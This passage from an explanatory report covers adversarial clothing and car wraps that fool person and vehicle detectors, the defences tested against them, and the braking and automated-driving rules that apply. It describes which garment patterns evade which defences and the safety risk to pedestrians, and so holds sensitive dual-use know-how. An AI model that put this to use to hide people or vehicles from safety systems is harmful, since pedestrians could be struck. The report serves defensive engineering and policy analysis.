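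Bruce Schneier, a security expert who is himself critical of surveillance, worries mainly that people will mistakenly rely on these products. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he calls them mostly "security theater", untested and liable to fail after the next software update. He also quotes the view that such fashion is a visible sign of resistance even when the designs don't work perfectly. A visible sign may be enough for a protest, but not for someone who would be in danger if a camera identified them. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) argues that inadequate physical tests in research can also harm people outside the study, particularly vulnerable minorities. Some tests are small; the posture results in *AdvSerial*, for example, come from ten videos.

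### The wrapped Toyota

The best-known public case involves a vehicle rather than a person. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, the security specialist Bill Swearingen and the automotive YouTube channel Donut Media presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern. They had tested the pattern by driving the Yaris past a Flock camera, which recorded it but reportedly did not classify it as a car. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern was effective.

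Swearingen also says that his system, noRecognition, has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, including software associated with Flock's readers and Axon's police body cameras. He bases this on about 31 million tests, which Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes as digital. He says in the same article that a pattern that defeats one program often fails against others, and that he is still looking for one that works against many. He therefore most likely means that he has a pattern to defeat each program, not that one pattern defeats all 11.

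*The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post, reports that Swearingen examined the detection model from a Flock camera, stored in a file whose name refers to YOLOv5. If he computed patterns on that model, they were much more likely to work against the camera than patterns computed on a different model.

There is little independent evidence. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* noted in August that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. In September, Carscoops (2026) followed up and reported that the wrap had to extend over the windows and that the method was far from usable by ordinary drivers.

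A single test is also hard to interpret because these cameras make mistakes with ordinary cars. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a report from Roseville, California, that the city's Flock cameras read plates correctly 29% of the time. Reading plates is different from detecting cars, but a convincing test would still need repeated passes by the same car, with and without the wrap.

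A search found no public reply from Flock to the test. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has defended the plate readers generally, saying that people misunderstand them and that they only take a "static picture" of a car and read its plate. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* disputes this because the company had repeatedly announced video features. Even if the cameras work as Langley describes, one that searches for the plate directly might still read it on a wrapped car.

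Despite the doubts, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for noRecognition's T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters by 4 September, against a goal of $5,000, according to rawveg.

### Whether a car could miss someone in privacy clothing

Some of those buyers will presumably wear the clothes while crossing roads, and a pattern computed for a high camera can also work from lower down. In *AdvSerial*'s angle simulation, the attack succeeded almost every time when the camera was level with the figure, roughly where a car's camera would be.

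*AdvSerial* also contains the only test found of garment patterns on a detector built for driving. The detector, Sparse4D-v3, combines images taken over time by several cameras around a car. The researchers ran it on a small part of nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving scenes.

| Pattern | Attack success rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.01% | 59.97% |
| AdvReal | 36.21% | 57.60% |
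| All-round texture (2022) | 42.59% | 56.82% |
| T-shirt pattern (2019) | 64.61% | 54.51% |
| AdvSerial | 65.84% | 51.91% |

The failure rate is already high without a pattern, and the strongest pattern raises it by about 30 percentage points. *AdvSerial* attributes its success to suppressing detections consistently over time, but that does not explain why the 2019 T-shirt pattern, which was computed without that goal, did almost as well. The test involved no lidar or brakes, so it shows that clothing patterns can affect a driving detector but does not show that a car would hit the wearer.

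Nobody appears to have published a test of how a car's automatic emergency braking responds to a garment sold for privacy. IIHS and AAA already test these braking systems with dummies in reflective clothing, and could do the same with a dummy in a shirt from noRecognition.

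## Engineering defences and how they hold up

Engineers can defend a detector by cleaning up its input images, by limiting what happens inside the network, or by training the network on attacked images. They can also leave the detector as it is and change how the car reacts when a detection is missing or doubtful. Most published work concerns the detector, and much of it dates from when the standard attack was a square patch on the chest.

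Test results for a defence depend heavily on whether the attacker took the defence into account. In the easier kind of test, researchers show the defended detector a pattern computed on the undefended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the pattern with the defence in place. The easier test has some value because someone in the street may well not know which defence a car uses. But anyone who gets hold of the product can take its software apart, as Bill Swearingen reportedly did with a Flock camera.

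### Finding and masking the patch

The most popular approach is to search the image for a suspicious region, blur it or paint over it, and pass the result to an ordinary detector. Programs differ in how they find the region. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) picks out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Jedi uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values are in a small window. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on pictures of patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that do not resemble ordinary images.

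*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences, nearly all of this kind, on 11 detectors and 94 patches from 13 attacks. The table gives the average precision (AP) for detecting people with six of these defences.

| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP for any detector and attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | not given |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
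| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car, whereas NutNet takes 71 milliseconds. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet was the best at restoring detection of the people they hid, so locating patches well does not guarantee a good defence. In a physical test with 30 printed patches, the defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. This matters on the road because a pedestrian stepping out towards an approaching car may well be facing it.

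All the patches in the table were generated against undefended detectors. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the defences, although defences with complex or random components resisted them better. With NAPGuard, Faster R-CNN had a mean AP of 85.8% in the benchmark. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked NAPGuard adaptively with a version of the 2019 patch and got 47.0%, compared with 37.3% for the same detector with no defence. The two tests used different sets of patches, but most of NAPGuard's protection seems to have depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

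### Limiting unusually strong features

Inside a detector, the image becomes a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small area. Vectors over an adversarial patch tend to be longer than those over ordinary surfaces. Feature norm clipping (FNC) therefore shortens every vector v that exceeds a limit c:

v′ = v · min(1, c / ‖v‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the vector's length. The program does not need to find the patch or know its size, which seems like a considerable advantage.

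Zhang and colleagues tested the FNC defence against a standard patch and an enlarged one with edges 1.5 times as long. On a pedestrian whose box is 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, the standard patch would cover about 13% of the box and the enlarged one about 30%. With the standard patch, FNC kept the AP of Faster R-CNN above 53%, compared with 37.3% without a defence. FNC also kept AP above 60% against enlarged patches computed on the undefended detector, but the benefit disappeared when the patches were computed with FNC in place.

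A plausible reason is that clipping limits each vector but not the number of vectors. If each clipped vector can contribute at most one unit of misleading evidence, a patch covering 10 cells of the grid can contribute 10 units, and one covering 40 cells can contribute 40. A large enough patch can therefore succeed without producing any unusually large vector.

### Why clothing defeats methods built for patches

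A shirt and trousers cover most of the body, which makes this problem much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial clothes against nine defended versions of Faster R-CNN. The defences included methods of the two kinds above, training the detector on faintly altered images, and a "defensive frame", a computed border that the program adds around every picture.

Two people wore the clothes and turned on the spot four metres from the camera. The table shows how often each version of the detector missed them, first in clothes made to fool the undefended version and then in one set made to defeat several defences.

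| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Single set made for several defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD (entropy and gradients) | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Defensive frame | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE (feature clipping) | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |
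| FNC | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The paper's abstract gives the undefended rate as 96.06% and the others as "over 64.84%", although the lowest of the nine is exactly 64.84%. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 128 frames, so differences of two or three points mean little. In the digital tests, clothes with a random texture left the undefended detector's AP at 88.5%, so the attack works because of the computed pattern, not merely because a busy print covers the body.

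The rates with SAC or NAPGuard are exactly the same as with no defence, and this also holds for two further sets of clothes in the study. Most likely the defences found nothing to mask. Networks trained on compact squares learn to detect a patch with its own border on a person, but the only border on a fully printed outfit is the outline of the body. *AdvSerial* reports that its garment pattern, which has few visible joins, also withstands NAPGuard.

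Finding the clothes would not solve the problem either, because blacking out a shirt and trousers would hide most of the pedestrian. The detector would have only a head, two hands and a pair of shoes to work with, whereas blacking out a small patch leaves the head, arms and legs visible.

Adversarial training looks excellent in the first column but poor in the second. Its miss rate was even higher, at 76.56%, against clothes made to beat that defence alone. The single set succeeded in more than 80% of cases from directly in front, whatever the defence, and the defences did best from the side. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with their clothing for visible and thermal cameras, which still had a success rate of at least 70% against eight defences, including Jedi, PAD and NAPGuard.

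### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. At each step a program alters the training image to make the detector fail, and the training then adjusts the detector to succeed on the altered image:

θ* = arg min_θ E_x [ max_{δ∈B} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's weights, x for an image with labels y, δ for the alteration, and L for the detector's error. B is the set of alterations the program may use, and it largely determines what the detector learns to resist. B usually consists of faint changes to every pixel of the image. Nobody in the street can make such changes, but they are mathematically convenient, and detectors trained on them also resist printed patterns to some extent.

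Li and colleagues found that training with patches instead was not enough. A detector trained only with small patches had an AP of 1.6% against the 2022 all-round texture. In a fuller version of their method, doubling the edge length of the training patches cut AP against that texture from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large, unrestricted patch destroys so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from.

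PBCAT combines small patches with faint noise over the whole image. It concentrates each patch on the parts of the region where changes most affect the detector's error. Adding the noise raised AP against the 2022 texture from 1.6% to 24.9%, and concentrating the patches then raised it to 63.3%. (The main results give 60.2% for what appears to be the same detector.) The noise seems to help because it trains the detector on alterations that cover the whole body without hiding it.

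On clean images, AP fell slightly on the Inria photographs, from 96.2% to 95.4%, and rose from 86.4% to 92.5% on rendered street scenes. According to *PBCAT*, training Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 44 hours, compared with 34 for ordinary adversarial training. The trained detector needs no extra computation in the car.

PBCAT still leaves many people undetected, and its results vary with the detector. With PBCAT, AP was 26.0% on FCOS, a one-stage design, against the 2023 camouflage, and 16.8% on the transformer DN-DETR against the 2022 texture. The reported gain of 28.1 points on FCOS against the 2019 patch is relative to ordinary adversarial training, which had made FCOS much worse. An untreated FCOS scored 53.9% and PBCAT 58.0%, an improvement of about four points.

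Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family, which many of the attacks in earlier sections target, because their method starts from a network already hardened against attacks and none was available for YOLO. Their physical test used four existing videos of people in clothes designed to fool undefended detectors. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, but ordinary adversarial training also works well against such clothes, as the 5.47% in the table above shows. Nobody appears to have made clothes designed to fool PBCAT itself.

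### A stronger combination from 2026

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, brought back masking and combined it with adversarial training. Their program, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), flags areas with unusually strong contrast at several scales, from fine speckle to broad blotches. At the finest scale it compares the pixels in blocks of two by two. If a and b are the brightness values in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, one of its three measurements is

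D = (b + d − a − c) / 2

In ASD's comparison, a block with 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right gives 0.6, while a uniform block gives 0 whatever its colour. ASD then averages each block and repeats the comparison at the next scale. It blurs the flagged areas, runs the detector on several versions of the image and merges the boxes with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The adversarially trained detector should resist patterns that are too faint for ASD to flag.

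This study and *PBCAT* share four authors and use nearly the same tests, so their Faster R-CNN results are roughly comparable. The table gives AP under adaptive attack.

| Defence | No attack | Held-board patch (2019) | All-round texture (2022) | Camouflage clothing (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
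| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| ASD and adversarial training | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The 2026 paper reports an improvement of 21.73 points over earlier defences, averaged over these three attacks and the 2019 T-shirt pattern, but that comparison did not include PBCAT. Over the three attacks in the table, the lead over PBCAT is about six points, though PBCAT did slightly better against camouflage. Combining ASD with a PBCAT detector would be an obvious next step.

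Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks more thoroughly than most, using three. The first was optimised against the whole defended system, the second also penalised the contrast that ASD measures, and the third kept the pattern's contrast below the level ASD flags. Without adversarial training, the low-contrast attack reduced AP to 58.78%. With it, none of the three reduced AP below 88.00%. They report this comparison only for the 2019 patch, not for clothing.

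They also give a proof to explain why the two halves complement each other. It shows that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the contrast at scale i changes by at most 2ⁱε, so faint patterns have little contrast. From this they conclude that a pattern with little contrast at these scales must be faint, and that adversarial training therefore covers whatever ASD misses. This doesn't follow, because a uniform change of colour can be large without having any contrast. The case for the combination therefore rests on the experiments.

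In the physical test, the team replayed videos of people wearing the 2022 and 2023 clothes. ASD with adversarial training found the wearer in every case, but adversarial training alone reached 99% and 100%. A defence's performance can depend heavily on the garment. In the same test, LGS had an AP of 98.8% against the camouflage but only 0.4% against the all-round texture.

Full ASD raised the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels an extra half a metre in that time, which seems acceptable, but the same computer could process only about 18 frames a second instead of 44. A faster version took 23.3 milliseconds and scored 78.9% against the 2019 patch. The team also trained a version of YOLOv8 adversarially, with a different core network because the original lost too much accuracy. Even so, its AP on ordinary photographs was only 66.3%, which would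 make it a poor choice for a car that very rarely encounters an adversarial shirt.

### A guarantee for small patches

All the defences described so far rely on experience with known attacks, so a cleverer attack may defeat any of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) presented the first such proof for object detectors, and Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, extended it to many more objects.

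ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. Wherever a single patch is, some of these partial images exclude it completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in them. For example, if a pedestrian wears a patch on the stomach, blacking out everything below a line across the chest removes the patch but leaves the head and shoulders visible.

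This produces many boxes for the same object, so the program removes duplicates. It deletes a box b from a half-image if a box from the complete image covers more than a fraction τ of b. An attacker controls the complete image and could try to plant a box there to get the correct box deleted, so the guarantee has to allow for this.

Let B* be the true box around a person, |B*| its area, and |b \ B*| the area of b that lies outside B*. Suppose that for every permitted position of the patch there is a half-image that excludes the patch and on which the detector finds a box b of the correct class with

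( τ |b| − |b \ B*| ) / |B*| > T

Then, whatever the patch looks like, the final output contains a box b′ of the correct class with

|B* ∩ b′| / |B*| > T

The output always includes a box that covers more than a share T of the person, because a planted box can only remove b by covering most of it, and so must also cover part of the person. For the pedestrian with a box 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, if the detector finds the top 60 by 60 pixels on the half-image and τ is 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 3,600 / 10,800 = 0.2. A patch in any position for which this holds cannot reduce the coverage below a fifth of the true box.

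The guarantee assumes one patch that stays within a stated size. Xiang and colleagues mostly used a square covering 1% of the image, and they set T to 0, so that any overlap with the object counts. Within the size limit, the attacker may know everything about the defence and choose every pixel of the patch, and the guarantee does not rely on printing or lighting to weaken the attack. The table shows the share of objects with a guarantee when ObjectSeeker used the YOLOR detector. The two image collections contain many kinds of object, not just people.

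| Image collection | AP without defence | AP with defence | Certified, patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Accuracy falls by only about one point. The larger drawback is speed, because with 30 lines in each direction, the detector has to process 120 half-images as well as the original. Eight graphics cards made this 6.6 times faster, and further optimisation cut the time to 40 milliseconds per image. A robotaxi with 13 cameras would need that much computation for each camera, unless it ran the check on only some frames, as the researchers suggest.

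A patch worn by the pedestrian is the hardest case for the proof, and fewer than one object in five has a guarantee against it. The others may still be safe, since a missing proof does not mean that a working attack exists. Certification also requires the object's true bounding box. Engineers can therefore calculate the percentage of certified objects in labelled test images, but a car's software cannot check whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian ahead.

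The size limit also causes problems for road use. One per cent of a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel image is about 20,700 pixels, nearly twice the area of the 60-by-180 box. A patch that size could cover a distant pedestrian completely, and no method could then give a guarantee. The clothes of someone close to a doorway camera take up far more than 1% of the image, so they exceed the limit. Clothes may also appear as several separate areas. When the researchers allowed two patches of half the size, the certified share for patches on the object was 5.1% in a small test.

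More recent certified methods mostly deal with labels for a whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers images with several kinds of object. For patches of up to 2% of the image, its guaranteed precision is 56% at a guaranteed recall of 50%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses patches of a similar size. *MRCert* (2026) can determine, under certain conditions, whether an image contains one patch or more than one. A guarantee that an image contains a person somewhere may be useful for an alarm, but a car also needs the person's location.

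### Consistency over time and between sensors

A defence outside the detector checks for signs that the detector has failed, such as a pedestrian disappearing in the middle of an open road. People leave a camera's view by walking out of the frame or behind something, so if a tracked pedestrian vanishes with nothing in front of them, the detector has probably lost them. A planner could then treat that stretch of road as occupied for longer than it would if the person had walked behind a van.

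Like a tracker, this check doesn't help if the detector never finds the pedestrian. It also preserves false detections. If the detector briefly mistakes a cloud of steam for a person, that "person" also vanishes in open road, and the car would slow down unnecessarily.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal a person the camera never detected, so a car can treat a mismatch as a warning as well as combining the sensors' detections. If lidar detects a narrow object about as tall as a person and the camera detects nothing there, one of them is wrong. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies and found no defences that take account of consistency between sensors. They also warn that the logic for reconciling sensors becomes a target itself.

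Ordinary driving produces plenty of mismatches too. With the invented rates used earlier, where the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and lidar 2%, about 7% of pedestrians would be detected by one sensor and missed by the other, even without an attack. A car that made an emergency stop at every mismatch would endanger the traffic behind it, so a mismatch is a better trigger for slowing down early than for braking hard.

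### Braking for any obstacle

A car can avoid hitting a person without classifying them as one. Class-independent obstacle braking checks only whether something solid occupies the space the car is about to drive through. With lidar, a program can remove the points that belong to the road surface and check whether enough of the remaining ones lie in the car's path. This check does not use the label "person", so a pattern that suppresses the label does not affect it.

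The lidar signal from a pedestrian can be strong even at a distance. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions. At 30 metres they are about 10 centimetres apart, and a person half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall returns roughly 80 points. At 60 metres the same person returns about 20. It can be hard to tell whether 20 points are a pedestrian or a signpost, but this rule doesn't depend on the distinction, because the car should avoid hitting either one.

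Class-independent braking responds only to obstacles in the car's path, so it treats a person standing at the kerb the same as a bollard, even though the person may step out. Someone who starts walking two metres from the edge of the path takes about 1.4 seconds to reach it. At 35 mph the car covers 22 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance under hard braking. A system that recognises the pedestrian can begin to slow when they start walking, while one that relies only on obstacles in its path does not brake until they enter it, which may be too late. Class-independent braking is therefore useful as a backup for a pedestrian detector but is a poor replacement for one.

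A car that doesn't classify objects is also prone to false braking. Plastic bags, spray, exhaust fumes and overhanging twigs can reflect laser pulses, and the car cannot identify a bag as safe to drive over. Engineers can require a minimum height, a minimum number of points or detection in several frames in a row, but each filter has a drawback. For example, a minimum height that excludes debris may also exclude a person lying in the road.

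An invented example shows how strict the filters have to be. Suppose the rule makes ten decisions a second and one in a million is wrong, causing a false emergency stop every 28 hours of driving. If once every 100,000 hours it saves a pedestrian whom every other part of the system has missed, it causes about 3,600 false stops for each person saved. Suppose also that a rear-end collision does a hundredth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian. The rule then does more good than harm only if fewer than about 3% of the false stops cause a rear-end collision.

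In Tempe, Uber's system waited one second before emergency braking in case the alarm was false. A car could instead brake gently during that second. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a second at full speed stops in about 36 metres. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the first second and then at 6 m/s², it stops in about 30. Stopping six metres sooner could prevent a collision, and if the alarm is false, the car has lost less than 5 mph.

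A camera-only car has no lidar data, so it has to estimate from images which parts of the space ahead are occupied, normally with another trained network. Because that network does not need to recognise people, a pattern designed to suppress the "person" label may work less well against it, but the pattern is still in the images it processes. A search found no published test of adversarial clothing against such a network, and no measurement of how often class-independent braking on a production car is triggered when nothing is in the way. Class-independent braking based on lidar can also be attacked, because removing the laser points removes the evidence it depends on.

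### Slowing down when perception is uncertain

If a car can reliably detect people only within a distance d, it should drive slowly enough to stop within d. With a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the highest speed that allows this is

v = −at + √( a²t² + 2ad )

A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time from about 36 mph if it reliably detects a pedestrian at 30 metres, from about 24 mph at 15 metres, and from about 16 mph at 8 metres. The simulations described earlier support this, since driving at 25 mph instead of 35 mph prevented most of the collisions with the 2019 T-shirt pattern. A lower speed also makes any remaining collision less severe, and unlike defences inside the detector, it works the same way whatever the pattern looks like.

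A car can easily measure darkness, glare or a dirty lens and slow down in response, but it cannot detect an adversarial shirt this way because the detector's output is the same as on an empty road. Lower speed helps against such an attack only if the car drives slowly wherever people are likely to be, or if something else signals a problem, such as a mismatch between sensors, a tracked object that disappears on open road, or a program that finds suspicious patterns.

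Pattern alarms would currently raise far too many false alerts. One such defence, DetectorGuard, raises an alert when it detects signs that a patch is hiding something. When Xiang and colleagues ran it with YOLOR on unaltered images, it raised a false alert on 5.2% of the VOC images and 2.4% of the COCO images. At ten frames a second, those rates would mean a false alert every two to four seconds. Requiring several alerts in a row would remove some of them, but a harmless poster or a boldly patterned shirt may trigger the alarm in every frame.

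Attackers can also exploit a car that slows down for anything suspicious. A printed sheet on a lamp post could delay every robotaxi on the street without hiding any pedestrians from them.

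## Safety rules, standards and legal responsibility

Official tests of pedestrian emergency braking use a standard dummy in good weather, and none includes clothing or objects designed to fool a detector. Broader rules on cybersecurity and automated driving require manufacturers to manage risks that no fixed test covers. An approval authority could treat an adversarial shirt as an attack on the vehicle or as something unusual encountered on the road, and that choice largely determines whether these rules apply to it.

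| Rule | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Deliberate deception of a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | Emergency braking | In force | No test |
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Emergency braking | Final, with compliance due in September 2029; delay to 2031 proposed | No test |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force | General duty to resist cyberattacks |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | In force | General duty to assess threats; unclear whether a worn pattern counts |
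| UN rules on automated driving systems | Cars that drive themselves | Adopted in June 2026 | Depends on the manufacturer's safety case |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | In force, but not directly applicable to type-approved vehicles | Named explicitly |

### What the emergency-braking tests cover

FMVSS 127 applies to cars and light trucks in the United States. According to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from a maker of test equipment, it sets higher speeds than UN Regulation 152 and does not allow the car to touch the dummy. The text in the online federal code, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires automatic braking for pedestrians at speeds between about 6 and 45 mph and describes these tests:

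| Dummy | Speed of the car | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and dark |

Testers run the dark tests at 0.2 lux or less, about the light of a full moon, with low beams in some runs and high beams in others. The road must be dry, the sensors clean and the air free of rain, fog and smoke, and the car may not drive towards a low sun.

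The dummy always faces sideways when it crosses and away from the car when it stands or walks ahead. Even if a tester put an adversarial shirt on it, a pattern on the chest would hardly be visible from the car. Earlier studies found that such patterns work best from the front.

The federal rules on test devices, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define the dummy by its appearance and its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Their stated aim is repeatable test results. That is a good reason to use one standard figure, but it also means the tests reveal little about how well a car detects people in unusual clothes. The definition also omits body heat, which matters for a car that relies on a thermal camera.

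The test with the child leaves the car the least time to react. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the car's path, and the child walks at 5 km/h, so the child may come into view about 1.6 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, the car is then 22 metres away. It needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², or 11 metres at 9 m/s², which leaves between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds to detect the child and build up braking force. A pattern that delayed detection by half a second could make the car fail the test.

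The general braking requirement refers to a "pedestrian", not only to the dummy. A lawyer could argue that a car violates it by never braking for someone in a patterned shirt, even if the car passes every test. A manufacturer would reply that the test conditions, which include the dummy, define what the law requires. The standard also requires a warning light when the system detects a malfunction, including performance lost to a blocked sensor, but an adversarial shirt does not block a sensor or cause a fault that the car could report.

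Manufacturers currently have until September 2029 to comply with the US automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as decided, but the agency still has to consider public comments. NHTSA says preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

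The industry has also challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. The dispute is about whether cars can reliably pass even the ordinary tests, so a test with adversarial clothing is unlikely to come soon.

UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. Its pedestrian requirements assume daylight, a dry road and an unambiguous situation, and allow some contact at higher speeds. In the EU, all new cars have needed emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. China's own standard is GB 39901-2025. Neither Regulation 152 nor the Chinese standard is known to require a test with clothing designed to deceive pedestrian detection.

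### Automated driving and the safety case

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver must take over when asked. The car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across its path at up to 5 km/h. Such encounters are unusual because the system may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation also requires that cyberattacks do not impair the system, which manufacturers demonstrate by complying with Regulation 155.

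In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted broader rules for automated driving. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation for countries with other systems, such as the United States. The rules start in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They cover Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and more automated systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

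A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that vehicles must also have a system for storing driving data.

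To address adversarial clothing, a manufacturer might claim in its safety case that the car can brake for a person-sized object using lidar alone. The manufacturer would then need evidence from tests in which the camera's detector misses the pedestrian. An assessor could reject the claim if the car's software requires the camera and the lidar to agree before braking.

The comparison with a human driver can be read strictly or leniently. On the strict reading, a car that hits someone wearing an adversarial shirt fails, because a careful driver can see the wearer. The lenient reading compares safety across all driving, so a car could fail in that case and still pass. Suppose human drivers hit ten pedestrians over a certain distance, while automated cars driving the same distance hit four in ordinary conditions and one more because of a deceptive pattern. The automated cars would have halved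 the number of collisions, even though a human driver would probably have avoided the last one.

Much will depend on the guidance accompanying the rules, which was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, wrote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

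Several countries are adding rules of their own:

- **European Union:** For fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users in relevant scenarios, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex. Whether an adversarial shirt is a relevant scenario is again a matter of judgement.
- **Britain:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful and competent human driver as its standard. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.
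- **China:** By June 2026, officials had finished drafting a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and had submitted it for approval, as Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports. It adds uniform test scenarios to the UN approach, so regulators could introduce a deceptive garment as one more scenario.
- **United States:** NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation to help form the government's position, including on possible rules at home.

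### Whether a worn pattern is a cyberattack

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A narrow reading of this definition excludes an adversarial shirt because every component works as designed, but a broader reading covers it because the shirt exploits a weakness in an electronic component, the computer running the detector, to disable a function of the car.

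The regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, such as false messages sent to the vehicle, and requires them to consider other relevant threats as well. An approval authority could therefore ask about adversarial patterns without waiting for an amendment. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a supplement that revised the examples of spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a system false information, but its summary does not make clear whether a printed pattern counts as spoofing.

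A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers automated driving, leans towards the narrow reading. It describes reportable incidents as including any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the computers that operate the vehicle. This is broader than the earlier wording, which required an attacker to have compromised the unit. But a manufacturer could still decide that an adversarial shirt is not a threat to a control unit, and report the resulting collision only as a safety incident.

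In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the Dutch vehicle authority RDW supported, Gao criticises existing rules for focusing on the vehicle and its components and neglecting threats from the surroundings, including adversarial attacks. The experiments concern traffic signs, and the thesis predates the new UN rules. Those rules require a safety case, which could close part of this gap, but only if assessors ask about such threats.

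### How the engineering standards divide the problem

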